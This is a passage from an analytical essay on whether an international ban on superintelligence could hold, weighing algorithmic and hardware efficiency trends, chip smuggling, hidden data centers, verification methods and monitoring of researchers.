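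Threefold is still a sensible middle figure. The experiments point to a lower rate, while the benchmark data and the work after the main phase point to a higher one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, but takes it from a 2024 study, so it is not new evidence. Treaty drafters should probably plan for the upper half of that range, because if they guess too low, their limits will be too loose and they may not find out in time.

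### Using a finished model

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score fell about 47% a quarter, or thirteenfold a year, across five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents, roughly 725 times less. That drop was much faster than average, since a thirteenfold yearly fall would have cut the price only about 47-fold in a year and a half.

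The price of a given score falls fastest right after a model first reaches it, at a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later, the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. Prices also fall faster for mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than for games (7- to 10-fold). The thirteenfold average covers the period since 2023, according to the full report behind the article, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026). An earlier Epoch AI analysis found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

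Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. After adjusting for model quality, prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Much of the gap probably arises because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu tracks prices across the market, where many buyers do not use the cheapest option.

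Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task has stopped falling. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and reasoning models increased their use of tokens faster than the price of each token fell. The quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into training data changes the yearly rate by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the main estimate. The thirteenfold figure is therefore best understood as the fall in the price of a fixed benchmark score for a buyer who always picks the cheapest model.

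### Why the thirteenfold rate does not apply to training

A price can fall without any change in technology, because a company can accept a smaller profit or lose money to win customers. Cheaper hardware also lowers prices. *The Price of Progress* (2025), another study led by Gundlach, tries to remove these effects. In its data, the price of a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. The researchers then looked only at open models, which anyone can download and many firms can compete to offer, and divided out the falling price of hardware. This left an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. The figure matches the training estimate but does not confirm it, because it measures the efficiency of running models rather than training them.

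Developers can also make a model cheaper to use by spending more on training. In the scaling law above, a model with fewer weights can reach the same loss if it trains on more text. Suppose a developer halves the number of weights and needs three times as much text. Training compute, roughly 6 × N × D, then rises by half. The cost of each answer falls by about half, because it depends mostly on the number of weights. The price would fall for customers even though the model took more compute to train.

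Another method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model is cheap to train and use, but only because someone has already paid for the large one. Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because the compute in the final training run does not reflect the large model's contribution. If a ban had worked so far, there would be no superintelligence to copy, so the first covert project would have to pay the full cost of inventing one.

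The price of using AI also affects how many people could run a forbidden model whose weights had leaked. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, although nobody had trained those models on such a card. Cheap AI labor could help a secret project do its own research, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that automated research could make algorithms improve even faster than they do now.

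### How many years a training limit might last

A simple formula turns these rates into a rough lifetime for a limit on training. Let C be the training compute that a dangerous system needs today, and S the largest run that someone could hide. Better algorithms divide C by a every year, and better hardware multiplies S by h. The two meet after T years, when C/a^T = S × h^T. Solving for T gives:

T = ln(C/S) / ln(a × h)

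The inputs below are assumptions for the sake of illustration.

- **Largest hidden run (S):** 5 × 10²³ FLOP. This is a year's work for the sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, again at half their top speed.
- **Compute for a dangerous system (C):** 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the size that the largest runs have likely passed.
- **Yearly algorithmic gain (a):** 3.
- **Yearly hardware gain (h):** 1 if the project can never hide more than sixteen H100-equivalents, or 1.35 if it can hide a fixed sum of money's worth of chips.

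The dangerous system then needs 2,000 times as much compute as the hidden cluster can supply. The natural logarithm of 2,000 is 7.6 and that of 3 is 1.1, so with no hardware gain, T is about 7 years. T is about 5.4 years with h at 1.35, and about 5.1 years with the newer hardware estimate of 1.49.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Reason for choosing it | Years if h = 1 | Years if h = 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
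| 2.1 | Experiments on small models | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| 3 | Baseline | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| 6 | Benchmark scores | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| 9 | Baseline plus gains after the main phase of training | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Someone who mistook the thirteenfold price figure for the algorithmic gain would estimate about three years instead of seven, and might conclude that a ban was hopeless.

The result is not very sensitive to C. If a dangerous system needs ten times as much compute, the baseline grows by only about two years. The size of the hidden cluster affects the baseline in the same way. A project that could hide 1,000 H100s, which would have cost about $26 million in 2025, would reach 10²⁷ FLOP's worth of ability in a little over three years, even without better hardware. How many chips a government could hide therefore matters as much as how fast algorithms improve.

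At a threefold yearly rate, keeping the limit as strict as it was on the first day would mean cutting it from sixteen chips to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and one after about two and a half years. After five years, the limit would be a fifteenth of an H100, less computing power than a good gaming computer already has. Governments could delay these cuts because the baseline starts with a 2,000-fold safety margin, but each year of delay would use up two-thirds of the remaining margin.

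### What the trends cannot show

Nobody knows C. Researchers can measure how fast the cost of an ability falls only after someone has achieved it, so the trends describe how quickly other developers catch up with existing models. They do not show whether methods like today's would produce superintelligence given enough computing, so the trends may not apply to it.

The assumed value of C, 10²⁷ FLOP, could easily be too low. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will go from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP in about a year and a half. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁷ FLOP and it is not superintelligent, C must be higher for that developer's methods. If C were 10³⁰ FLOP, the baseline with no hardware gain would be about 13 years. If superintelligence needs an idea that nobody has had yet, the formula can't be used until someone has it, because C has no value before then.

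Past progress was also very uneven. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they can explain, on a logarithmic scale, to the change from LSTMs to transformers. The smooth yearly rate is thus an average over long periods of little progress and rare jumps. A new design that needed a hundredth of the compute would take about four years off the baseline at once.

They also show that the measured rate depends on the starting point. In one of their calculations, the efficiency of a series of modern models trained with more and more compute grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but relative to a standard transformer it doubles once and then stops improving. A fast rate measured against 2012 methods therefore does not guarantee further savings on 2026 methods.

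The formula also covers only training. A project that has trained a system on sixteen chips still has only sixteen chips to run it on, and a few slow copies may be much less dangerous than a data center full of fast ones. A secret project would not automatically have the best algorithms, either. The formula assumes that the project can use every improvement as soon as anyone makes it. This is roughly true when researchers publish their work, but a ban on research would aim to lower *a* and keep new methods from reaching the project.

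## Whether costs would keep falling under a ban

All of these rates come from years when companies kept spending more on AI and almost nobody restricted their research. A ban would change both conditions. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a 2012 image-recognition model had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Hernandez and Brown expected similar gains mainly in areas with comparable investment. Forecasting costs under a ban therefore requires knowing what has been lowering them.

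### What makes chips cheaper

Chip sales help pay for the development of better chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Without those sales, chip companies would have much less reason, and less money, to design a new generation every year or two.

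Governments could cut off this demand fairly easily because so few firms are involved. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips. Scher and colleagues would use this concentration to track new chips, but warn that it is more likely to weaken the longer governments wait.

Manufacturers also learn by producing. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that each doubling of the total number of planes built cut the labor per plane by about a fifth, and other industries have since shown similar patterns. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the total amount of AI computing ever made doubles about every nine months. If governments froze yearly output at its present level, the next doubling would take roughly twenty months and the one after that more than three years. Stopping production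 completely would end this kind of learning.

It is hard to tell from history how much of the fall in costs would stop if production stopped. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested several forecasting rules on 62 technologies. Wright's rule, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows, worked best. A rule under which costs simply fall with time did nearly as well, because production had mostly grown at a steady rate. The two rules' predictions differ greatly once production stops.

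Hardware would still improve under a ban on AI chips, though probably more slowly, because phones, cars and game consoles also need better chips. A factory process developed for phone chips can make AI chips too. To stop hardware progress completely, governments would have to hold back ordinary electronics, which would be much less popular.

### What makes training more efficient

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues provide the best evidence that algorithmic progress depends on investment. They found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the training run. In small models, the advantage was about 8-fold at a low level of performance and 29-fold at a higher one. They estimate that it was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's training runs and 352-fold at the scale of 2023's. A second innovation, a better balance between model size and the amount of training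 text, also helps more in larger runs. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains the researchers can explain.

Compute budgets grew about fourfold a year over the same period, and this growth may have driven much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially. Researchers might not notice a method whose advantage appears only in runs they are not allowed to do. A literature review described in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* supports this conclusion, finding that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate.

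Barnett, who helped draft the MIRI agreement, reached a less encouraging result in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett listed 36 innovations used in two recent models and estimated that researchers could have developed about half of them with at most eight H100s. The MIRI draft would leave twice that many chips unmonitored. However, this count gives minor and major improvements equal weight, and the transformer contributed more than most of the others combined.

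Better data also reduces the compute needed for training, including in small runs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's published training recipe with each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025. In runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. These runs were a thousand times smaller than the smallest ones the MIRI draft would monitor. The tests were fairly easy and mostly multiple choice, so the result may not carry over to harder abilities. But a research ban that covered algorithms and ignored data would miss a large source of these gains.

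Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that many methods work better at scale but thinks this has little effect on measured progress. AI companies probably compare new methods with ones only a few months old, and compute does not grow much in that time. In an example with invented numbers, a year of new methods cuts the compute needed about threefold when the company measures the gain on its new, larger run, and 2.5-fold when it keeps the run at the old size. Using 2.5 instead of 3 would extend the seven-year baseline for a training limit to only a little over eight years.

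However, Davidson's argument is about companies whose stock of chips stays the same, so they could still run thousands of experiments. A ban that also took most of those chips away from research should slow progress much more than a cap on the size of individual runs would.

A cap on pretraining alone could also shift developers' work to other ways of improving models. Pretraining is the main phase in which a model learns to predict text. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that developers could use the time to find better training methods, and would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the training process rewards success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 did about equally well at predicting text, but o3 scored 149 on a scale of general capability and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement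 learning. The MIRI limits avoid part of this problem because they also cover later training.

### How long a slower decline would take

The formula for how long a training limit lasts can show what a partly successful ban would gain. As before, suppose a dangerous system needs 2,000 times as much compute as a hidden cluster can supply.

If a ban freezes algorithms but hardware keeps improving 1.35-fold a year, then:

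T = ln(2,000) / ln(1.35) ≈ 25 years

This applies to a project that can hide chips worth a fixed amount of money. If inspectors could instead limit every project to sixteen H100-equivalents, nothing in the formula would improve and the limit would never fail.

If a ban slows both trends until the combined gain is 1.1-fold a year, for example 5% from algorithms and 5% from hardware, then:

T = ln(2,000) / ln(1.1) ≈ 80 years

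A single discovery could make either forecast wrong. The last column assumes that, on the first day of the ban, somebody finds a method that needs a hundredth of the compute.

| Combined yearly gain | Scenario | Years | Years after a hundredfold discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Algorithms continue, hidden hardware fixed | 7 | 3 |
| 1.35 | Algorithms frozen, hardware continues | 25 | 10 |
| 1.1 | Both nearly stopped | 80 | 31 |
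| 1.05 | Both stopped more strictly | 156 | 61 |

The discovery shortens the baseline by only four years, but it shortens the 80-year ban by nearly fifty. The slower the trend, the more a ban depends on preventing surprises. Small errors in the rate also matter more, since a ban would last 76 years longer at 5% a year than at 10%. To last a century, a ban would have to keep the combined gain below about 8% a year.

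The 25-year figure may also be too long. A published method that looks useless in small runs could save a lot of compute in larger ones, so efficiency might improve as hardware did, even without new discoveries. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls this "moderate evidence" that restricting algorithmic research without restricting compute would not work.

No one has observed AI costs under a ban, so the slower rates in the table are guesses. Even measurements of progress without a ban are uncertain. An earlier version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 6,930-fold gain, while the current version accounts for a 3,360-fold gain over the same period. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, some estimates could change by almost a factor of ten under different statistical assumptions.

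Trends can also break suddenly. OpenAI has published the prediction error of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs can also reduce the error, so its fall does not measure algorithmic progress alone. Still, a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been badly wrong within months.

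A permanent ban could last despite continued progress if the total future gain stayed below 2,000-fold. If the combined gain started at 10% a year and the growth rate halved every twenty years, total progress would level off at about 16-fold and the limit would hold forever. The ban would therefore last only if something made progress level off.

### Physical limits and the human brain

Physical limits might stop hardware from improving. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated that the kind of chip used today could become about 200 times as energy-efficient as it was in 2023. After that, the energy needed to switch transistors and move signals between them would prevent further gains. If efficiency improved by 35% a year, chips would reach this limit in about 18 years. If price-performance stopped improving at the same point,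 a project that relied on hardware alone would have only a tenth of the 2,000-fold gain it needs.

Even after chips reach the limit on energy efficiency, factories could keep finding cheaper ways to make them. A government could also buy more chips and pay for the electricity to run them. Different kinds of hardware might get past the limit.

The human brain is stronger evidence against the idea that physical limits would keep a ban effective. It uses roughly 20 watts, while a single Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700. General intelligence therefore does not need a data center's worth of power, at least in a biological brain.

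How much computation the brain performs is much less certain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, puts the plausible range at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, and thinks that 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities with the right software. Aguirre uses a rough figure of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP a second, and notes that thirty years of learning at the higher rate comes to about 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the compute used to train GPT-4.

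The same calculation can be done for the sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, running at half their top speed.

| Brain's computation per second | Total over thirty years | Time for sixteen H100s to perform it |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | A week |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | Two years |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | Two centuries |

On the middle estimate, a small hidden cluster can already do as much computation in two years as a brain does in thirty. But it lacks a learning method as good as the brain's, and nobody knows how to write one. Evolution also shaped the brain before birth, so a machine starting from scratch may have to learn more than a person does in thirty years. Even matching a person would fall short of superintelligence. The comparison shows that training could become far more efficient within the laws of physics, but not when anyone would discover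 how.

### The argument that every delay ends

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological work effectively stops. If the conjecture is correct, superintelligence is possible, and science continues, then someone will eventually build it, and a ban could only delay this.

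If costs kept falling under a ban, that would be a fatal objection to a permanent ban, though not to a conditional halt, whose supporters only want to buy time. The conjecture is plausible because knowledge spreads between fields. A government can forbid research on AI training, but advances in neuroscience, statistics and ordinary software would keep making that research easier.

One reply to the conjecture is that people have left some technologies alone. Aguirre's examples are human cloning, changes to the human germ line and advanced biological weapons. But these cases cover only decades, and the conjecture is about what happens eventually. These technologies also offered governments far less wealth and military power than some leaders expect from superintelligence, so governments were less tempted to pursue them.

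A better reply is that superintelligence may require advanced chips as well as ideas. Anyone can rediscover an equation, but making advanced chips takes a supply chain that spans several countries and is expensive to maintain. The world could let the chip industry stagnate while medicine and physics kept advancing. But this reply depends on superintelligence needing a lot of advanced chips, which the brain comparison makes doubtful in the long run.

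The conjecture also has no deadline. At a combined gain of 1% a year, the 2,000-fold margin would last about 760 years, and a president who expected that would have little reason to care that the ban was not strictly permanent. Having no deadline also makes the conjecture almost impossible to test, because its defenders can always say that an unbuilt technology will be built later. The conjecture is a good reason to doubt that a ban would enforce itself, but it does not show that people could never maintain one.

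### Chips, methods and models that already exist

A ban would also start with a large stock of existing chips that governments could not easily take back. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Stopping production would not remove these chips, although they would fail over the years and nobody could replace them. Some are not where they are supposed to be. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

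Published methods last even longer than chips. The transformer is in textbooks, and engineers would still know it under a ban on teaching new research. But known methods may help a covert project less than the usual trend in algorithmic progress suggests. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) note in *GATE*, a model of the economic effects of AI, that algorithmic progress may lower the cost of existing abilities faster than it makes new ones possible.

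Released model weights give a covert project a head start. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B are public, and both models took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the most that the MIRI draft would allow for new models. Newer open models are much more capable. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which one, GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. A model this skilled can also write code for AI experiments.

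### AI systems that do research

Automated research may be the biggest threat to a freeze, because a ban on research would traditionally work by controlling a few thousand experts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how well the company's agents do research work. In October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the agents.

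The agents still succeeded only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users, compared with 79% at monitoring training runs. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise since March may not be due only to greater ability. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) gives a preliminary answer of no. These results don't show that a hidden cluster could replace a leading laboratory today, but success rates have at least doubled in seven months, so the agents' current limits are a poor basis for a ban meant to last for decades.

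Anthropic provides some evidence of how such agents affect the overall pace. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the company for eleven weeks and estimated that it now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

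Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below 50%. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and that computing power deserves part of the credit. Tadepalli uses a model in which the speed of progress depends on both inputs:

Progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

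The labor can come from people or AI. If this is roughly right, automated researchers cannot make up for a severe shortage of chips. If a ban cut research compute to 1% of its present level while AI multiplied research labor tenfold, progress would fall to about 45% of its present speed. A threefold yearly gain would become 1.6-fold, and the training limit would last about 15 years instead of seven, assuming hidden hardware did not improve.

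That is a real gain but far from permanent. To reach the 80-year scenario, again with hidden hardware fixed, governments would have to cut both labor and compute by about 91%. Watching human experts would not be enough, because the MIRI draft would let people keep using existing models. Its inspectors would also have to stop people from using those models for forbidden research.

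## Whether secret AI projects could be detected

Inspectors can only stop forbidden work on computers they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide verification into three jobs: keeping declared chips within the rules, getting every new chip into a monitored site, and finding existing undeclared chips. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that most effort goes into declared chips. But they expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as dangerous projects get smaller.

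### Following the chips

The easiest place to start monitoring is the chip factory. The supply of AI chips depends on ASML, TSMC and three makers of high-speed memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Scher (2025) guessed in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories make all the main processors. Inspectors could register each chip as it leaves the factory, confirm that it reaches a declared site and check that it stays there.

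In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. One of their reasons is that developers are learning to spread a single training run over many sites, so a search for very large buildings could miss it.

A chip register follows every chip individually, so its effectiveness does not depend much on the size of a project. However, a small project needs to divert fewer chips, and at some point chips from simpler factories might be good enough. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory would still be easier to find than the small data centers it supplied.

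Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

### Export controls as a test

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which gives some evidence of how well governments can control the chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90% confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

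Epoch AI estimated the total amount of smuggling in two ways, from cases of chips leaving legal channels and from reports on the dealers who sell them in China. Publicly alleged cases add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. About half of that comes from a single case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have found. Epoch AI's median assumption is a quarter, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

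*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, had already concluded that smuggling significantly undermines the controls. CNAS also found that earlier smuggling of American technology to China rarely led to penalties. Dealers made little effort to hide their sales. Epoch AI recounts that in 2024 a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell the restricted chips, and one vendor described a single order of 2,000.

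The controls have probably still held back China's largest projects. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

Leaky controls can therefore keep a country's biggest data centers small while letting through enough chips for many small projects. The MIRI draft would leave clusters with the equivalent of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored, and 660,000 H100-equivalents would fill about 41,000 such clusters. Small projects matter little if only a giant data center can produce superintelligence, but they would be disastrous for a ban if a few hundred chips were enough.

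A treaty would have some advantages over export controls. Reselling smuggled chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese police have no reason to stop it. Under a treaty, the American and Chinese governments would both have promised to find undeclared chips, and the register would cover the whole world. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project expects that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips using chip companies' customer records.

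The remaining 1.5% could still be dangerous. If Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate is right, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of that is 30,000. At half their top speed, these chips would perform about 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, which is enough for a dangerous system under the seven-year baseline's assumptions.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic and calculates that a covert project with 1.5% of a country's chips would need more than a decade to set off runaway self-improvement. But *Additional research for Plan A* reports that its researchers had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

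### Finding a hidden data center

If some chips are missing from the register, inspectors have to look for the buildings that house them. Epoch AI identifies AI data centers in satellite images by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and nearby electrical substation. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), an early survey, described infrared images as especially promising because the chips give off so much heat. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses satellite images to plan its nuclear inspections.

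Public detection methods work well for large data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a computer program found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips, but missed all the smaller ones. The sample included only a few small sites, so 10,000 chips is a rough guide to the smallest site that public methods can find. Intelligence agencies may have better tools.

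The table below shows how visible each site is and how quickly it could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the MIRI draft allows for a training run. The times are for chips running at half their top speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power use | Time to perform 10²⁴ FLOP | Visibility from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | Difficult to conceal |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Mostly detectable unless someone hides it |
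| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | No distinctive outward sign |
| 16 | About 16 kW | 2 years | Power use of about sixteen homes |

A site just large enough for satellites to find reliably could complete a forbidden training run in little more than a day. Such a site would have more than 600 times the chip limit in MIRI's draft. Satellite images can help enforce a ban on giant projects, but not the draft's limits.

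Electricity records have the same problem. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers are above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. For sites above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000, and millions of other businesses use similar amounts of power. Some factories also draw steady power day and night, as data centers do.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide a site. If a government actively concealed one, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

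### Checking the sites that inspectors know about

Inspectors have a much easier job inside a declared data center. They can count the chips, install cameras and question the staff. If they cannot tell what the chips are doing, they can insist that the owner turn off the power. These steps require permission to enter but no new technology. Scher and Thiergart conclude that physical access can often replace more advanced methods, most of which still need years of research.

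But governments and companies don't want a rival's inspectors to see their models and code, so researchers are looking for ways to check what chips do without revealing secrets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification:

- **Security features in the chips** would keep a trustworthy record of the programs that each chip runs.
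- **Network taps** would copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors could compare it with the work the owner declared.
- **Sensors** would measure such things as power use, to show whether the declared work accounts for everything the chips did.
- **Whistleblower programs** would protect and reward employees who report violations.
- **Interviews** would let inspectors look for inconsistencies in what the staff tell them.
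- **National intelligence** would include spying, intercepted communications and hacking.

Governments could fairly soon use the three layers that rely on people. The technical layers are less mature, and Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around them until researchers make substantial progress. Several chip designers, including Nvidia, already offer or plan some of the necessary security features. The UK AI Security Institute has used such features in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. But a feature that protects a cooperative company's secrets may not withstand tampering by a government that owns the chips.

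Researchers have begun to build and test parts of this system. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the electric current an Nvidia H200 chip draws during training, inference and other work. The recordings include training hidden within a declared service for customers, the kind of cheating inspectors would most need to catch. This is useful progress, but measuring one chip in a test setup is much easier than monitoring a data center whose owner is trying to fool the sensors.

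*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a cluster. The owner would later have to show that the declared work matches those fingerprints. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the work on a computer that both sides trust. Rounding differences can make an honest repeat give slightly different results, a problem that *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) tries to remove for inference. These methods work only on computers that have been declared.

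Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing the AI Futures Project's plan, put the cost of the first monitoring hardware at several billion dollars. They expect the hardware to add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data center.

A more serious limitation is that Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Because AI keeps getting cheaper, they consider it "likely unviable" to prevent violations indefinitely. They would use verification to gain time, so that governments could understand new AI abilities and prepare defenses before those abilities spread. Limits on chip production, and perhaps on expensive experiments, could extend that time at a high cost. This counts against a permanent ban, especially since the researchers think verification can work, but a conditional halt might need no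 more time than they hope to gain.

### Watching the researchers

Governments could also look for secret projects by monitoring people with AI expertise. Scher (2026) estimates in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that thousands to tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. That is few enough for governments to interview many of them and notice if a group of leading researchers disappears from public view.

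Scher lists 28 possible measures. Whistleblower programs, interviews and ordinary intelligence work could start quickly. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a good model for paying informants. It gives people who report financial crimes 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Other measures, such as using AI to check all of a company's code for forbidden research, need more development. Inspectors would have to be sure that the company had handed over all its code and that nobody could trick the AI reviewer.

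Monitoring large declared clusters would also make secret research less useful. Someone might invent a better training method on a few hidden chips but would need much more computing power to take full advantage of it. Inspectors who reviewed every training run on the declared clusters could look for undisclosed methods.

It would be very hard to stop researchers from developing new innovations. They developed about half of the recent innovations in Barnett's study with at most eight H100 chips, which Scher calls "effectively undetectable". Scher hopes that criminal penalties and social stigma would reduce frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but describes this as speculative.

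Whistleblowers are also less likely to expose smaller projects. If each member of a secret project has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in any given year, the chance that none of its *n* members does so is 0.99ⁿ. A project of 500 people would have less than a 1% chance of getting through the year without a report, while a project of 20 would have an 82% chance.

Automating research could shrink projects to that size. If AI agents do most of the research, a secret project needs fewer people, and inspectors can no longer find it by watching the experts. They would instead have to find the chips the agents run on. Scher therefore considers secret data centers the hardest challenge, and one that gets worse if governments wait until AI can do the research.

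### Why a state's project is harder to find

A company that breaks a ban has to hide the project from its own government. The police can search its offices, tax officials can read its accounts, and the electricity supplier can report its power use. Its staff can report it to the authorities and expect protection. Most companies would obey the law, because breaking it could lose them investors and customers.

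A government that cheats controls most of these sources of information. It can classify the site, close the airspace above it and withhold electricity records. It can also choose loyal staff and punish anyone who talks. If this lowered each person's yearly chance of reporting from 1% to 0.1%, a 500-person project's chance of going a year without a report would rise from less than 1% to 61%. Over ten years, its chance would still be below 1%. But these figures assume that people decide independently, which people in a secret program don't, and the Soviet Union hid a huge illegal weapons program for much longer than ten years.

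Governments would also know in advance that a treaty was coming. Scher warned in the 2025 talk that the United States and China might each set aside some chips and top scientists before the first count. Longer negotiations would give them more time to do so. Each might see this as insurance against cheating by the other, but both would then have the secret projects that the treaty was supposed to prevent.

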